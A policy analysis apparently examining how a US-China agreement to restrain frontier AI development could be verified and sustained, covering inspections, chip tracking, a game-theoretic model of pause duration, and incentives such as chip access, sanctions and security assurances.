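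After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Saddam Hussein destroyed most of his forbidden weapons but kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because he feared for his own security. American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected him. A ruler who obstructs inspectors may therefore be complying with the agreement and hiding something else.

AI makes the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets especially hard. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that cooperation is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Advanced AI meets both conditions. The first means inspectors need to see more, and the second means they learn more secrets in the process.

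A Chinese data centre might run an online shop, a police surveillance system and software for planning missile strikes. An inspector who sees every job could learn which people the police are watching and which targets the army has chosen. But if Beijing keeps inspectors out of the military rooms, it can train a forbidden model there. *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center summary of a talk by Vaynman, makes the general point that monitoring data can reveal other capabilities or targets.

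An autocrat has more reason than an American president to refuse outside inspection. Both would refuse to show foreigners their military plans, but the autocrat also depends on surveillance and secret policing to stay in office.

The location of a data centre is less sensitive than what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. Counting chips therefore seems more acceptable to states than examining what the chips do, and a cap on chip ownership should be easier to negotiate than a ban on certain kinds of training.

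China could also move military and police work to separate buildings and admit inspectors only to the civilian ones. The draft treaty suggests lighter monitoring for sensitive clusters, though it warns that states might see different rules for different sites as unfair. The exempt sites would need a strict size limit, or they would become the obvious place to cheat. Even a limit of 2,000 chips per site would not be enough if Beijing could exempt as many sites as it liked, since 20 sites would give it 40,000 chips that nobody inspected.

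Washington would want such protections too, mainly because inspectors in its leading laboratories could steal models and methods.

### What a closed political system changes

Building a frontier model takes so many people that it is hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Any of these contributors might have noticed a large violation, as might the people who built the data centres or supplied the chips.

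The proposed whistleblower programme is designed for a state that tries to silence company employees. Staff would take turns visiting an office that the inspectors had secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so guards outside could not tell who had talked. Employees would compare the company's declarations with what they knew, and could report a mismatch without handing over any code. Successful whistleblowers might receive money or asylum. In interviews, by contrast, inspectors would question staff directly and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

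These methods need little new technology, but it is hard to know how well they would work in China. Asylum for an engineer doesn't protect his parents if they are still in China. The state could restrict a secret project to a few people it had vetted and watched, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering. Spying in China is also difficult. In 2017 The New York Times reported that China had dismantled the CIA's network in the country, beginning in 2010, and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen of the agency's sources.

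Human sources in a closed state are also likely to fail together, because the same security services would vet the engineers, prepare them for interviews and hunt for spies. If whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49 per cent, well above the 32 per cent needed to deter the ruler with moderate gains. But if defeating one method meant defeating all three, the combined chance would stay at 20 per cent, and the ruler would cheat.

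Methods that don't rely on people inside China are more reliable. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite images to find 119 apparent missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. A data centre is harder to recognise because it looks much like a warehouse, but its power lines and cooling equipment can reveal what it is. Beijing also doesn't control foreign suppliers' sales and customs records. Chinese public records are less dependable because Beijing can withhold them. In 2023 it restricted foreign access to several corporate databases that researchers had used to study China's technology industry.

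American projects are much easier to watch. When xAI built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, an environmental group flew over it in 2025 and photographed 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Opponents threatened to sue, and local newspapers covered the dispute, so Chinese officials could freely read about it. A private laboratory would find it hard to hide a very large project, though the American government could still hide a military one.

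Because the United States is more open, Washington would learn more from equal inspection rights than Beijing would, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to chips. That openness also helps the agreement by making it easier for China to check that its rival is holding back. This assurance may be enough for a ruler who fears unsafe AI.

Even if inspectors found a forbidden model, they might not know whether Beijing had ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each government to report violations on its territory. A government ought to discover them before foreigners do, so its failure to report one would suggest that it was involved. This would make it harder for a ruler to blame a rogue company. But it would not be proof, since a government can be slow to notice a violation, as Beijing was with the CFC-11 breach.

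### China's own chips

Chip records are most useful to outsiders when foreign companies make the chips. Nvidia designs its chips in America and has most of them made in Taiwan, so outsiders can trace their production and legal sale without relying on Chinese records. These foreign records are becoming less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026.

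Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment, such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China. But the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes AI chips with older equipment, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

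Equipment sales give outsiders a rough idea of how many silicon wafers a Chinese factory can process, but less idea of how many of the resulting chips work. For example, a hypothetical factory that processes 20,000 wafers a year, with 60 chips on each, would make 360,000 working chips if 30 per cent are good and 600,000 if half are. The difference of 240,000 chips could fill several secret data centres.

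Inspectors inside the factories could settle the question, and there are few enough factories to make this practical. But the inspectors would also learn how well China's chip manufacturing was going, which Washington would use to design its next export controls, and some of the factories may also make military chips. Beijing would have to reveal an important secret to make its declarations believable, and the number of unrecorded chips will grow until it does.

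### Which promises could meet the threshold today

No one has measured the chance of catching a Chinese breach, so these judgements are rough. Outsiders must also discover a breach while there is still time to respond. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, which gives outsiders time to learn of it from satellite images or suppliers. A training run in an existing building may take only a few months, and Chinese laboratories are about six months behind American ones.

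Outsiders could probably detect some failures to report an AI incident. If a Chinese agent broke into a foreign network, the victim might trace the attack. An accident inside a Chinese laboratory could stay secret for years. But China would give up so little by keeping a promise to report incidents that even a modest chance of exposure might deter a cover-up.

Outsiders can partly check compliance with a duty to test models before release. Foreign experts can examine any model that China offers to the public and compare their findings with the developer's test results. They can't examine models that a laboratory or ministry keeps to itself, which may be the most dangerous.

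A high cap on total compute has the best chance among the promises that restrict what a state can build. Checking it requires no access to code, and China's chip shortage helps because a secret cluster big enough to matter would take a noticeable share of the national supply away from companies that want it. With declarations, inspections of large sites and monitors in the chip factories, the chance of detection could plausibly exceed 32 per cent. With intelligence alone, it might exceed that level for a very large new site, but probably not for a project spread over many smaller ones. A cap would therefore need a margin wide enough that a few thousand hidden chips did not change the balance.

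A ban on large training runs could not reliably meet the threshold now, but it might after a year or two of preparation if China accepted permanent inspectors, restricted connections between chips and close monitoring of declared sites. A complete shutdown of AI data centres would be easier to check, since idle chips draw almost no power, but it would also stop the AI services that factories and ministries increasingly rely on. A pause that stopped training but allowed inference would need the same checks as the ban.

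Limits on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest for outsiders to check. From outside, a thousand AI agents doing research on their successor look much like a thousand agents writing software for customers. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, which is the information governments and their laboratories most want to protect.

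## How long an agreement could hold, and what would prolong it

Inspectors who can deter a secret breach in the first month of an AI pause may fail to deter one two years later, even if they work just as well. Gan, an economist, attributes this to the growing supply of chips. A pause stops both countries from training better models, but they would probably keep building data centres. A secret project that starts later would therefore have more compute and take less time to reach the frontier set by the pause, which leaves the other side less time to respond. How long an agreement lasts then depends on its terms and on what the two governments can offer or threaten.

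### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind, much like the United States and China. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by borrowing from the leader, which ChinaTalk calls drafting. Suppose the gap is 60 units and the follower gains 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from borrowing. If the leader halts, catching up takes about 12 months rather than the six it would take at that speed, because the follower has less to borrow as it gets closer.

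In symbols, let G be the gap, a the follower's own progress each month, and δ the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month. Catching a halted leader then takes

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. This formula holds the speed of research constant. In the full model, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A pause keeps the gap at 60 units, but a secret project that starts two years into it has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The response window is this time minus however long the leader needs to restart its own work.

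### What each side will pay for monitoring

Gan then asks when two countries would agree to a pause and keep it. Cooperation is worth V to a country, a breach that nobody answers is worth U, and an open race is worth R. A cheat gets U if nobody finds the breach within the response window of w months. If the other side does find it and restarts, the cheat gets only R. When inspections would uncover a breach m times a month on average, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as

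m ≥ (1/w) ln[(U − R)/(V − R)].

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring a country needs. But no country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. If one unit of monitoring costs each country k, then

m ≤ (V − R)/k.

An agreement can hold only while both countries meet both conditions, so the monitoring it needs must not burden either country more than the agreement benefits it.

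In Gan's example, V is 2.5, U is 3.2, R is 1 and k is 27. With a 12-month window, the countries need monitoring to produce 0.032 findings a month to deter a breach, and would pay for up to 0.056. The two rates become equal 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would cost more than the agreement was worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
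|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's speed, not 13 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

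Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making a breach more attractive. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a cheater to catch up.

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would catch only 32 per cent of breaches in time. (The match with the 32 per cent threshold in this report's first example is a coincidence.) That detection rate is enough to deter a ruler who calculates correctly, but one who miscalculated and cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

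The agreement holds only to month 2.9 if both countries expect that, whether they cooperate or race, the leader will end up with 60 per cent of strategic control instead of half. The follower then gains too little from the agreement to stay in it longer. This supports Beijing's complaint that a pause would lock in American dominance, and suggests that China would need some compensation to stay.

### How much to trust the dates

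The model's numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control. The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the example, a leader that waited the full three years would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so a breach by the follower would not be decisive if only that achievement mattered.

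Other omissions suggest that the dates are too late. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the danger of revealing secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main reason arms control is rare. If Xi Jinping minded this exposure as much as the bill for the inspections, the effect would be the same as doubling the bill, and the agreement would never start. Gan also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which leaves out generals who want the forbidden AI and an American election that might bring in a president who wants to leave the agreement.

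The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates. It also suggests that capping total compute could prolong an agreement, because the follower's catch-up time changes only as compute grows. If both countries stopped adding chips, that time would stay at 12 months. A cap is also the easiest serious limit for outsiders to check, but it would leave factories and ministries fewer chips to run existing models, which would reduce growth from adoption.

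### How a ruler's fears change the date

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control, but a ruler would consider his own chances of staying in power instead. Suppose the follower's ruler thinks a country racing alone has a 25 per cent chance of disaster, rather than the 20 per cent in the example. He is then less tempted to breach the agreement, and under Gan's formulas it lasts until about month 29. If he instead values control at 5, perhaps because he expects America to use superior AI against his regime, it ends at about month 11. Fairly small changes in what he fears therefore affect how long the agreement lasts about as much as halving the cost of inspections.

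An agreement can fail if one side fears a race too much to respond to the other's cheating. Monitoring deters cheating only if the victim would restart development after discovering the breach. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, on which Gan draws, an all-out race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, so the threat to restart is empty. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Deterrence would be weakest if an American president were terrified of racing and a Chinese leader knew this but did not share the fear.

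### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which it describes in *AI 2040* as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example lasts without extra safety research or cheaper monitoring.

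Plan A offers an authoritarian ruler a good deal. He would regulate frontier AI jointly with Washington and would not have to fear a sudden American superintelligence. His economy might also keep growing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that GDP could double every year even during the slowdown. That forecast is speculative, but the plan at least does not require a ruler to accept stagnation.

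In return Xi would have to open China's AI research to the world and accept that America could destroy China's data centres. China could destroy America's too, but whichever country attacked would lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese ones do not, so the president and Xi "bargain and threaten" until Xi gives in. The plan's defenders reply that improvising like this, with research open, would still be better than the present situation. An autocrat might even prefer bargaining to a vote he could lose. But when two leaders decide case by case what the agreement forbids, they will also disagree about what counts as a breach.

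The essay argues that China probably would not want the deal, because it is a confident, rising power and may not believe an American lead of about eight months could be fatal. Plan A's defenders concede this would weaken China's motive, but say America would want a deal more if China caught up. That is plausible, but in Gan's model an agreement between near equals also ends sooner, if it can start at all.

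The monitoring in Plan A might give China's ruling party a reason to stay in the agreement at its citizens' expense, which the plan's supporters would not want. To check what chips are doing, governments would have physical access to most of the questions people ask AI systems and the answers they get. The plan includes privacy protections for some consumers, but the essay points out that nothing would force either government to keep them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the plan overlooks how AI could concentrate power further in the Chinese party-state.

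### A halt that could last decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of 2025, would stop progress much earlier. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these would otherwise let smaller training runs produce dangerous models.

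The draft gives Beijing more formal status than any existing AI agreement. China and the United States would be the first members of an executive council that runs the whole system, and America would give up its technological lead. An autocrat would also find many of the draft's methods familiar, because it puts chips in a few known places and tracks researchers. The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse this, but says that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be worse.

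However, the halt could last for decades, and it would end only after researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems. A ruler would probably give up the gains from better models for the rest of his life. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. The draft's ban on research partly addresses this, but it depends on monitoring thousands of scientists. The draft also admits that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggests starting with transparency and building up in stages.

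### Safety without a bargain

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which would require no sacrifice from Beijing. Each country would make its own AI safer because it believes its security requires it, whatever the other does. They would share warnings and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, provided these improve safety much more than capability. Sheehan would accept a technique that made a rival's model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

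This approach requires no promise from the ruler, so he has none to break. It aims to raise A, his own loss from unsafe AI, by showing him a danger that his advisers may have missed or hidden. In an earlier example, raising A from 1 point to 4 made a breach unprofitable even if nobody was watching. Chinese experts also have more to contribute than they did two years ago. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

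But a ruler who knows the danger may still race if he has no assurance that his rival will hold back, and this approach only gives him a better idea of what his rival understands. Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough. Dialogue may also persuade Chinese leaders less than a fright would, and they have had none comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until that crisis, and that the first two agreements followed nine months later.

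### Chips as a reward and a threat

Access to chips is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. If China received chips only while it kept its promise, it would lose future supplies by breaking it. The Gulf states have accepted security conditions in exchange for chips on these terms.

Chinese demand for American chips remains enormous, although recent reports can suggest otherwise. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-tier chip, the H200, and Chinese companies ordered more than two million of them. In January, *China Reportedly Asks Domestic Companies To Pause On Nvidia H200 Chip Orders* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that Beijing had then told several companies to pause their orders. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that by mid-November about 600,000 H200s were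 in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times reported that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply.

The same companies have ordered about six million of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, for some $70 billion, but expect to receive only about 1 per cent of them in the coming months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. The weak orders for H200s therefore probably reflect Beijing's policy more than a lack of need. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold out of the chip by August, and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

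Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. An agreement is easier to enforce with rented chips than with sold ones, because a data centre can cut off a customer overnight, while a chip already in Shenzhen can't be taken back. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Washington could in principle grant these licences in return for restraint, but Bessent presented the rule as a way to curtail access, not as something to trade.

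Tighter chip controls leave Washington with less to take away, because a country already barred from the best chips loses little more by breaking an agreement. Threats therefore work only if America first offers something it can withdraw. Congress could make such an offer hard to believe. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licences for sales to China.

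Sheehan opposes the trade altogether, arguing that officials who do safety work as a concession will do it half-heartedly. That is a good objection to trading chips for better safety tests, but it matters less for a limit on compute, which inspectors can check whatever the officials' motives. Gan's model points to a more serious problem. Chips that reward China for keeping a pause also let it catch up faster if it breaks the pause, so the reward shortens the agreement it is meant to prolong. Washington could reduce this danger by supplying chips only to inspected data centres, or by renting the chips out.

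The threat of cutting off American chips would weaken if China could make its own. Suppose that 5 of the 15 points a ruler would lose if caught come from losing those chips. Once China can replace them, he loses only 10, and the chance of detection needed to deter him rises from 32 to 40 per cent. Chips made in China also wouldn't appear in foreign sales records, so he would be less likely to be caught. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", but he has a political interest in saying so. Beijing is giving up usable chips now to catch up sooner, and each new American restriction strengthens its case for doing so. An agreement that relied on chip supplies would therefore need some other support by the 2030s.

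### Benefits and prestige

Shared benefits could give China a reason to comply even after it no longer depends on foreign chips. The draft treaty suggests offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a joint programme supplied medical or scientific AI year by year, a violator would lose the next year's supply. But if China could copy and keep a model, having it would give China no reason to go on complying. A model that ran only on foreign computers would create the kind of dependence China is trying to avoid. Growth also seems to matter only modestly to Xi's hold on power, so benefits to the Chinese public may not change his decision.

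America would give up less by granting China equal status. If Xi helped lead a global AI body, he could present restraint as leadership instead of submission, and he would lose some of that standing if an open exit or an exposed breach wrecked the body. But a ruler gets most of the prestige when he signs, and he keeps it as long as any breach stays secret. Xi may not even welcome the comparison with a superpower treaty. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to build nuclear coordination after the missile crisis, and the person answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

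### Sanctions and faster punishments

Sanctions increase what China would lose from a breach without giving it anything in advance. Under the draft treaty, members respond to a breach first with diplomacy and economic penalties, and may then disrupt a forbidden project. But sanctions can take years to hurt, while the response window in Gan's example falls below six months within two years. An autocrat can also shift much of the pain onto people outside his ruling coalition.

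Washington may hesitate to act even when it has evidence. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat. A government that holds back to protect a trade truce might also hold back to protect an AI agreement.

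Plan A's threat to destroy compute could be carried out fast enough, but it would be hard to use sensibly. Experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, so a government might not get the clear warning that radar gives of a missile attack. A government might also destroy its rival's data centres over an unrelated quarrel, and accept losing its own, if it thought the rival would suffer more. Each ruler would have to trust the other's judgement in a crisis, and it is hard to imagine Xi giving any American president the power to destroy China's compute.

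### Assurances that America will not topple the regime

If Beijing's strongest reason to cheat is fear of American AI, reducing that fear may help. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. In the earlier example of a ruler who feared American AI, assurances that cut what he gains by cheating from 15 points to 8 would lower the chance of detection needed to deter him from about 37 to about 17 per cent.

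Public promises are the easiest method, but America could break them once it had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest are therefore interested in "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted one. They suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour and using hardware that prevents AI from having certain abilities. They think such measures could work in combination, though probably not on a rival convinced that America could and would attack.

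These assurances protect countries, but an autocrat wants protection for his regime. The Communist Party could lose power even if China's borders stayed intact. Security minister Chen Yixin's first worry was AI-assisted opposition at home, which could arise without an attack on China. To satisfy him, Washington would have to promise not to help Chinese dissidents with AI, and perhaps also to stop American companies and activists from helping them. Few presidents would agree to that, and the courts might block it.

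A limit that binds both countries avoids part of this difficulty. As long as it holds, America does not gain overwhelming power that it would have to promise not to abuse, and Beijing can judge the danger by counting American chips.
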